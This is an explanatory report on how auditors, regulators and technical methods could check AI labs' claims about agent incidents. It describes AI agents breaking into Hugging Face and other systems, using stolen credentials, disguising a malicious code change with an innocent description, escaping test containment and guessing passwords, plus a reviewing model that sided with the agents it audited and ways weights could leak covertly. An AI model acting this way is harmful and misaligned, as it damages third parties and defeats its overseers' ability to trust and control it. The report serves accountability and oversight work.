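| Data sought matches a benchmark question | Almost none, though strong on the task | Anyone can run a public benchmark | A developer's list of its test runs |
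| Names and tags mentioning OpenAI | Weak; better in bulk and before July 2026 | A customer or outside tester chose the label, or the model misnamed itself | The same string in OpenAI's own transcripts |
| Similar tactics at about the same time | Moderate | Other agents found or copied the same workaround | Timestamps matched against OpenAI's egress log |
| Visits linked to OpenAI, then a halt | Moderate | A crawler visited, and the tasks ended by themselves | OpenAI's record of when and why it stopped the runs |
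| Many shared cloud addresses | Strong | Both groups used the same relay or address pool | Microsoft's record of which customer held the addresses |

The clues are stronger in combination, provided they don't all share a weakness. A customer running thousands of OpenAI agents could explain the names, the tactics and the AI-written code, so those three together are weaker evidence that OpenAI was the operator than they might seem. The shared addresses are harder to explain this way, because they lead back to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own.

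The investigations are also not independent of each other. All three people who wrote the RubyGems report also worked on the wiki report, and Rowan H-J used Transluce's data. Most of the later attributions depend on resemblance to the wiki agents. If OpenAI had never confirmed the identity of the wiki agents, the researchers would have been comparing one set of unidentified agents with another.

### What leaves no public trace

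On 1 October, Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, published the results of a 48-hour investigation that used only public data. Smalley reports that the startup found agents had accessed mostly public data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the FBI, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, also found that agents had got into systems that organisations use to prepare new versions of their websites. As far as the researchers knew, the data there was public too.

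Majid and colleagues examined activity that others had already linked to OpenAI, so their report adds more about what the agents did than about whose they were. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that were erased or that outsiders could not open.

The agents had tried to create accounts with scanning services and temporary email providers. Messages in a temporary mailbox disappear when the mailbox expires, and outsiders can't see activity in a private account. Cable and colleagues had the same difficulty with urlquery, which also allows private scans. They could not rule out a successful attack run privately or through a different service.

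Public traces are therefore much better for refuting a denial than for supporting one. If a lab says its agents never used a certain website, a single well-attributed trace is enough to disprove the claim. If researchers find no public traces, the agents may have stayed off the site, or they may have used it in ways the public can't see.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab's agents were involved in an incident, and that researchers would find and recognise public traces of one in ten such incidents. A search that finds nothing then lowers the chance of involvement only to about 18%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but the researchers found the wiki partly because they had guessed what kind of site to look for, so they may have missed kinds they didn't think of.

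A lab can also leave outsiders with nothing to refute by not answering their questions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. The wiki embarrassed OpenAI when it came to light, but the company had given no answer for it to contradict.

These methods work best on agents that use public services and name their developer in what they do there. OpenAI's agents did both, which may largely explain why researchers found so many of them. Claude's break-ins during Irregular's tests were discovered when Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts, and Gemini's when a newspaper questioned Google. The many public traces leading to OpenAI are therefore poor evidence that other developers' agents behaved better.

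## Outside investigators, auditors and authorities

The researchers who linked OpenAI's agents to a German wiki never saw OpenAI's transcripts. They could show that the company had kept quiet about something, but not what else it knew. Outsiders need to see the developer's records to check the fifth premise of a denial, that the developer would have reported whatever it found.

A lab's willingness to disclose what it finds matters as much as the quality of its search. Suppose a lab's search never misses an incident, but the lab would conceal half of those it found. Its announcement that it found nothing is no stronger evidence than the same announcement from an honest lab whose search misses half of all incidents. If the chance that its model was involved was 20% beforehand, either announcement lowers it only to about 11%.

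### Six days at OpenAI

The best-known outside check so far is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, published on 26 August 2026. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits for its analysis. It probably didn't depend on these credits, since METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million from funders in the preceding six months.

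OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the *New York Times*, complained that OpenAI had allowed data on only one week.

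The investigators examined how the agents behaved, after OpenAI had already said whose they were. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, so they did not audit how OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its models or whether it had missed other incidents. The scope also excluded whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, and whether the intrusion was part of a wider pattern. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

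METR's agreement with OpenAI limited what it investigated, which is easy to overlook in a document with "independent investigation" in its title. Nine days after METR published, outside researchers revealed the thousands of messages on the German wiki. METR hadn't reported them because the agreement didn't cover them.

OpenAI also selected the transcripts. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned how OpenAI had put the set together and noted that it was incomplete. To its credit, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them a broader set of 1,196. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. If an agent had attacked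 somebody without using the main message board, and its transcript didn't match OpenAI's search terms, the investigators would probably never have seen that transcript.

They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. An auditor would do better to bring an open-weight model from another developer and run it on the lab's premises, so that the transcripts wouldn't have to leave.

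OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version. It also removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

I don't think these terms are unusual for voluntary access, but they put investigators in an awkward position, as METR acknowledges in a footnote.

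METR was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but investigators who need a company's permission to investigate again have a reason to be gentle with it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

METR's agreement with Anthropic, which the company announced on 9 September, is much broader. It covers the four break-ins during Irregular's tests. It initially runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

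Access to other periods is the most useful of these terms for checking a denial, because it lets METR look for incidents that Anthropic hasn't reported. The January break-in had already been discovered during preparations for the investigation.

METR had apparently published no findings on the four incidents by early December. Its publications list had none on 23 November, and its home page had none on 5 December. Eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November, but the work may have started later or the two sides may have extended it.

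In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was also getting "employee-like access" for broader risk assessments. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives the details. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

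Earlier terms for outside reviewers were far more restrictive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal account of its risks. Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, but it made no redactions.

Even investigators with extensive access may not be able to show the public their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. An audit of a developer's denial that its model was involved in an incident would involve fewer trade secrets, but it might depend heavily on customer data, which Anthropic can also redact.

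### What an auditor of a denial would need

After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months. These proposals are for explaining an incident that everyone agrees happened. An auditor checking a denial may have no known transcript to start from, and would need:

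- a list of everywhere the model could have run, including unreleased checkpoints, outside testers and cloud resellers
- the raw logs, including egress logs, and a record of what the developer has deleted
- the developer's search queries, its instructions to any model that reviewed the results, and the cases it found but decided not to report
- the right to run different searches on the same systems
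- the freedom to publish that it could not confirm the denial

An auditor could pick 300 jobs at random from the records used to allocate computing time and ask for the transcript of each. If all 300 transcripts exist, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least about 99% of the jobs have one. In a company that runs a million jobs, about 10,000 could still lack a transcript.

Random sampling is very unlikely to find the break-ins themselves. Anthropic's four known incidents involved seven runs among roughly 481 million transcripts. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have had about a one in 7,000 chance of seeing any of the seven. Auditors therefore need to run targeted searches and plant test cases that the developer's staff don't know about.

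The cases the developer decided not to report are just as important, because they would show whether it found nothing or found something it didn't consider serious.

Outsiders have already done parts of this work. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same with some of Anthropic's systems in the spring. These exercises give some indication of how often a lab's monitors can miss misbehaviour, but they don't establish whether a particular incident took place.

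Auditors have the same difficulties with their own records. On 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations had produced "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties". It promised more detail soon but had listed no follow-up among its publications by 23 November. Without that detail, outsiders can't judge METR's statement any better than they can judge a lab's.

METR also disclosed that in March, thieves stole one of its API keys and used it to run public models at METR's expense. If they had used those models in an attack, the developers' records would have shown the activity under METR's account. An inventory therefore has to include testers' accounts, and an auditor can't assume that all activity on them was the testers' own.

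### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to talk

A developer that admits its model broke into a company risks being sued by the victim and questioned by the police. In his letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal wrote that break-ins by its agents "could be considered a federal crime". Disclosure also damages the developer's reputation and tends to bring more questions. In the same letter, Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents escaped containment and did something unauthorised.

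Contracts with testers can also discourage disclosure. A testing firm has to protect its clients' confidential information and wants to keep their business, so it has little reason to name a client that hasn't come forward. This may be why Irregular wouldn't say in August whether other companies were affected, though the firm didn't give this reason.

The main reason for a developer to be candid is that someone else may reveal the incident first, as happened to OpenAI with the wiki and to Google with Gemini's break-ins. Suppose being caught hiding an incident harms a company five times as much as admitting it. A company that considered only its own interests would then hide any incident with less than a 20% chance of coming to light. Hugging Face had detailed logs and had already disclosed its intrusion publicly, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. Two of the three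 organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing. Developers are most tempted to hide incidents like these, where the victims depend most on them to speak up.

One company's disclosure can also put pressure on others to disclose. When Anthropic published its July review, it encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews, and a lab that didn't would have had trouble explaining why.

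Outsiders may also learn of incidents from employees. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. It said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

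California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities. It mainly protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53. An engineer who knew that a model had guessed a stranger's password might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

### What the authorities can demand

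Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined that incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates plane crashes, and it can issue subpoenas and require airlines to preserve wreckage and records. In an AI incident, the evidence to preserve would be transcripts, which a developer may otherwise delete after 30 days.

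Existing rules mostly apply to incidents that a company already knows about, but some of them also reach denials.

| Rule or process | What triggers it | Does it cover a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident"; it has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's handling of it |
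| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models; the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if the developer makes it in reply to a formal request for information |
| US congressional investigation | A committee decides to investigate | Yes, if the developer knowingly gives the committee a false answer |
| Police investigation or lawsuit | A suspected crime or a legal claim | Yes, because a court can order the company to produce the records behind it |
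| White House accord | Companies volunteer | Only if the company's agreement with its auditor includes it |

Most of the incidents of 2026 would not have counted as critical safety incidents under SB 53. The law's definition generally requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The actions of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face might meet that definition, but Gemini's guessing of a password almost certainly wouldn't. The law also bans misleading statements, but it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect an honest lab that had searched badly.

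The European rules go further. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks them to look for serious incidents, including by checking media reports. It also asks them to report an incident when they think it reasonably likely that their model caused it. A company in OpenAI's position on 20 July, when it judged the two incidents "likely related", could not wait for proof before reporting. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that the Act did not apply to that model.

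In the US, Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. IAPP reports that his letter to OpenAI on behalf of a Senate subcommittee contained 16 questions, due by 1 October. Senator Blumenthal had set a deadline of 24 September for answers to his own letter. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, and whether they had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole operation. A senator's letter cannot force a company to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Lying to a committee's investigation is a federal crime, though that law probably does not cover a reply to one senator acting alone.

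A court can obtain more from a developer than someone writing a letter can. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations. A victim of an intrusion could ask a court for similar orders, but would first need enough evidence against a particular developer to bring a case.

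Governments can also be victims. Australia has its own records of the agent that breached its Medicare statistics portal, and Canada may have records of the attempts on its national library's search service. They can compare a developer's answers with these records, which most regulators could not do. But their police would usually need cooperation from the US or the developer to get the transcripts.

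Six members of the US House have introduced a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Representative Lieu's office. California's SB 813 would set up a framework of independent verification organisations, and CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses the bill's progress. A security audit of a model could uncover poor logging, but it wouldn't necessarily examine a company's claims about past incidents.

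Outside auditors may arrive sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. If those standards covered how long companies keep transcripts and who can delete them, later denials would be easier to check. An auditor would still need permission to investigate a particular denial, and would have to negotiate the terms with the company before being hired.

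## Technical ways to prove what a lab did and did not run

An auditor with access to a lab still has to rely on records the lab wrote. Several techniques could reduce how much the auditor must take on trust, but most are much better at proving that a run took place than at proving that none did, which makes them less useful for checking a lab's denial.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash-chained log, the software computes each entry's code from the entry's text together with the code of the entry before it. Suppose a lab's log for one morning has three entries (the codes are invented, and real ones are much longer):

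| Entry | Text | Previous entry's code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, run starts | none | 7c2e |
| 2 | 09:05, run contacts an outside server | 7c2e | b419 |
| 3 | 09:10, run ends | b419 | 03fa |

At 09:15 the lab sends the latest code, 03fa, to an auditor, who can't work out the entries from it. That afternoon, somebody at the lab deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still contains b419, which no longer matches any earlier entry, so a check of the chain finds the gap. That person can repair the chain by recalculating entry 3 as if it had followed entry 1, but entry 3's code then changes, for example to e85d. The repaired log is consistent, so the deletion can be detected only by comparing the log's latest code with the auditor's copy of 03fa. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log like this for AI agents, warns that someone with enough access could rewrite the whole log, and that only a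 code stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

If the software had never recorded the contact with the outside server, the chain would run straight from entry 1 to entry 3, the lab would send the auditor the code e85d at 09:15, and every later check would succeed. The chain proves that nobody has changed the records since the lab sent the code, but not that the lab recorded everything.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signing or hashing a log cannot establish that it is complete. An agent that did only what its log contains and one that also did something else can produce identical logs, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether anything was left out. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed and hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway has recorded four. The gateway's record can reveal the missing email because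 the agent doesn't write that record.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's software falsify its own log as it ran. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified all 28 logs. The researchers also kept a separate ledger, outside the agent software, of what passed between the software and the model. In another set of runs, comparing logs with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. Of the AI models that read altered logs without a ledger, the best noticed only about half of the alterations.

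When a customer runs the agent, the developer's copy of each request can serve as this second record. But when the lab runs its own model, both records belong to the lab, so an independent record has to come from someone else, such as the victim or the lab's network provider.

Hash chains take little computation, and tools for building them already exist. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool whose logs customers can verify and the vendor cannot edit. But Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

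Deleting the contents of old entries to meet privacy rules needn't break the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the contents but keeps each entry's code, so an investigator could still verify the chain and establish that an entry had existed, but could not read what it said.

### Signed statements from the hardware

Some chips can attest to what they are running. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the signed hash with a hash of the software the lab claims to use. If the hash also covers the weights, it identifies the checkpoint.

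A lab could extend this to individual replies by having the protected software sign a receipt for each one. The receipt would contain the time and hashes of the checkpoint, the prompt and the reply. After the Hugging Face intrusion, such receipts would have let outsiders check OpenAI's account of which agent actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol and which came from its research prototype. The receipts wouldn't have shown where either checkpoint came from, because even slight fine-tuning changes the hash completely.

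Receipts also do little to support a lab's denial if the lab has chips that can run a model without issuing them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that accounts for all of a chip's work and idle time. An operator could then produce a signed statement that a set of chips had done no AI work in a particular month.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates attestation of model runs as near-term, meaning that the components exist but need perhaps two or three years of integration. None of the twenty mechanisms it surveys was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. A lab is less capable than a state, but it physically possesses the chips.

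### Agents that identify themselves to websites

Under Meunier and Major's draft standard for signed web requests, a bot's operator publishes its public keys at a standard web address, and each request points the website to them. According to *web-bot-auth* on natielimelech-en.pages.dev, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel can verify them.

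If a website keeps a signed request, the operator would find it hard to deny sending it, unless somebody had stolen the key. A missing signature supports the operator's denial only if the operator forces all its agents' traffic through a system that signs it. Traffic from an agent that has escaped from a sealed test probably won't pass through that system. Signatures also wouldn't have helped the websites that OpenAI's agents visited through urlquery, because urlquery's browser sent those requests.

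### Repeating a run to see whether the model produced it

An auditor with the weights and the prompt can run a model again and compare the output with the recorded reply. But the two often differ even when the lab has been honest. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies, even though the model was set to choose its most probable token every time.

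Their own method allows for this noise. A model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so the provider records the seed that generates those numbers and the auditor reuses it. The auditor's model then picks the same token more than 98% of the time, and the method measures how far apart the choices are when they differ. On three models of up to 30 billion parameters, it could distinguish the real model from a cheaper, compressed version almost perfectly after a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. A small change in the randomness setting was harder to detect on one model when honest providers used different hardware. Karvonen and colleagues did not test neighbouring checkpoints, which might also be hard to tell apart.

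Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the noise is predictable. If the lab records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together at each step, an auditor can usually reproduce the calculation to the last bit. The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya's program imitated several types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors and matched all 71 million intermediate values it compared in one part of a small model.

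An auditor can check a random sample of replies, which takes less work than checking them all. If a lab has falsified a fraction *p* of its records, checking *k* of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works against a lab that falsifies records routinely, but it would probably miss a single false transcript or a single break-in.

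Zero-knowledge proofs would let a lab prove that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the weights. They give the strongest guarantee but require the most computation. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system would need about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that proofs usually take minutes per query, which is still slow for an agent that makes hundreds of requests. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers, and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters. But it warns that proving a replay isn't evidence that the original run took place. Someone could run the model today and present the result as last month's transcript.

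Replays would still have been useful to METR, which found falsified tool records in the transcripts from OpenAI. If someone edits the model's words or names the wrong checkpoint, a replay should expose the change. It would not expose a false tool result, because that result is part of the model's input. The auditor would have to compare the result with a record from the tool itself. To allow a replay, OpenAI would also have to restore its deactivated research prototype.

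None of these methods lets Google prove that Gemini did not write an attacker's script, because Google cannot repeat a run without its prompt and seed.

### Leaving no room for an unlogged run

A lab could try to prove that it did not carry out a particular run by accounting for all its computing capacity. It would list every chip it has, show what each was doing, and demonstrate that too little time was left for that run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting and proposes it mainly for detecting large, undeclared uses of AI chips.

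Unfortunately, agents need so little computing power that a lab could account for nearly all of its hardware's time and still leave room for thousands of them. Suppose a lab has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and accounts for 99% of their time. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 1,000 accelerators working continuously. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 2,000 tokens per second per accelerator for a large cluster. At that rate, the 1,000 accelerators could produce two million tokens per second, enough for 40,000 agents at once if each writes 50 tokens per second. With a much larger model running at a tenth of that speed, they could still support 4,000.

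To rule out even one agent at the faster speed, the lab would have to account for all but one four-millionth of its capacity. No lab is likely to manage this, partly because declared and actual work differ for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a lab that declares a training run as 10²⁵ operations when it took 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

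Outsiders could measure a lab's electricity use instead of trusting the lab's figures. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The energy a chip uses per operation depends heavily on the number format and somewhat on the numbers themselves, so an operator can do its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

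In the worst case, based on measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The declared work takes 42% of the available time, and the hidden work fills the other 58% using a simpler number format that runs twice as fast (0.58 × 2 = 1.16). The 1.16 is an upper bound, and the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. With the tightest additional checks they considered, including repeating the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. For the lab in the example, that would still allow hidden work equivalent to 5,900 accelerators.

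Another approach is to identify the kind of work a chip is doing from its electrical pattern. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply and trained a detector on its permitted work, which was running a model or sitting idle. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. An undeclared agent also runs a model, so its electrical pattern might look the same as permitted work.

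Accounting for network traffic seems more promising than accounting for chips, because an agent can't attack anyone outside without sending data out. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and gives the hashes to an auditor, while the lab keeps the traffic. The auditor can later pick a hash and require the lab to produce the matching data at a secure facility, where software checks the data without showing it to the auditor. After an incident, the auditor could use the victim's timestamps to choose which hashes to check instead of relying on random sampling. Nobody has built the device, and it would work only if every connection out of the building passed through it.

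### Runs outside the lab's buildings

Even a perfect account of the lab's own chips and cables would support only the operator and infrastructure claims, not the claim that nobody used the weights.

Cloud companies, outside testers and customers have hardware that the lab's inventory doesn't cover. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much computing each cloud provider supplies to each customer. A customer could get around this by spreading its work over several providers, so the providers would need to share information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also raises the possibility of small, secret data centres. A thief would need far less hardware to run a stolen model than the lab needed to train it.

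The lab would therefore also have to show that no copy of the weights had leaked, and monitoring its traffic may not be enough. Honest reruns of a model can differ slightly, and an insider could use the room this leaves to hide the weights in ordinary replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way even if auditors rerun the model to check its replies. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Bit-exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage in the replies the auditor checks, but they can't recover a copy that has already leaked.

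### Searching a lab's logs without reading them

A victim may want to know whether a stolen key or session identifier appears in a lab's transcripts, but the lab has to protect everybody else's conversations. Exchanging hashes of the strings isn't safe enough. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, for example, so the lab could hash them all and identify the ones the victim sent.

Private set intersection solves this problem. In one version, the victim turns each of its strings into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power *a*, using arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse. The lab raises the results to its own secret power *b* and returns them. It also turns its own strings into numbers the same way, raises them to the power *b*, and sends them to the victim, who raises them to the power *a*. Since (*h*^*a*)^*b* equals (*h*^*b*)^*a*, a string that both sides hold produces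 the same final number. The victim learns which of its strings match, and the lab learns only how many strings the victim has.

The search would have to be narrow. If each of Anthropic's 481 million scanned transcripts contained 1,000 different strings, the company would have to send 481 billion numbers, or about 15 terabytes at 32 bytes each. Limiting the search to a few days around the attack would greatly reduce the amount of data. The method also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a key that the agent had encoded or split up.

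Keeping both sides' data private doesn't stop either side from cheating. A lab could leave the incriminating transcript out of its set. To rule this out, the lab would have to prove that the set came from a log whose hash it had deposited before the incident, and even then the log might be incomplete. A victim, or someone posing as one, could submit guesses about the lab's other customers. An outside authority could limit this by approving only long, random strings from the victim's own logs.

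The victim can also test the search by opening an ordinary account with the lab beforehand, sending a few harmless messages containing random strings, and including those strings in its list. If the search doesn't find them, it is faulty. This test would catch a careless search of customers' logs, but it wouldn't reveal that the lab had removed one particular transcript.

The simpler alternative is for a neutral party to hold the logs, or have access to them, and search them on the victim's behalf. It can look for encoded strings, compare timestamps and read the surrounding text, so it is much more likely to recognise the incident. The victim has to show it the relevant strings, times and addresses, and should replace any stolen credentials first. The lab need not see this evidence until there is a match, which matters because a dishonest lab that saw it earlier would know exactly what to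 explain away.

### What is ready, and the objections to using it

Most of the methods that could support a denial exist only in experiments or on paper.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness for checking a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained logs | Tools available; outside copies of the latest hash uncommon in agent software | Events that nobody recorded |
| Signed web requests | In use by some operators; the standard is a draft | Agents that don't sign |
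| Attested runs with signed receipts | Components exist; integration still needed | Chips that issue no receipts |
| Replaying runs | Demonstrated on open-weight models | Missing transcripts |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated, but slow for large models | Missing transcripts |
| Power and current monitoring | Demonstrated on single chips | Too coarse to exclude a few agents |
| Hashing all data centre traffic | Proposed | Other routes out, and copied weights |
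| Private set intersection with a lab's logs | Established technique; no known use by a lab for this purpose | A lab that leaves records out |

A lab could reasonably decline to produce a zero-knowledge proof for every reply because of the cost, but depositing a hash with an outsider every few minutes costs almost nothing.

The privacy objection is more serious. The more thorough schemes conflict with zero data retention, because a lab can't answer an auditor's challenge about traffic it has deleted.

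Labs also have reason to worry about security. A neutral party holding several labs' transcripts would be a very attractive target, and an auditor who replays runs needs access to weights that the lab is trying to protect. Equipment installed to detect leaks could also leak data itself. Cankaya and colleagues try to address this by letting the lab observe everything their device sends to the auditor, so the lab can confirm that only hashes leave. They haven't yet tested the design against skilled attackers.
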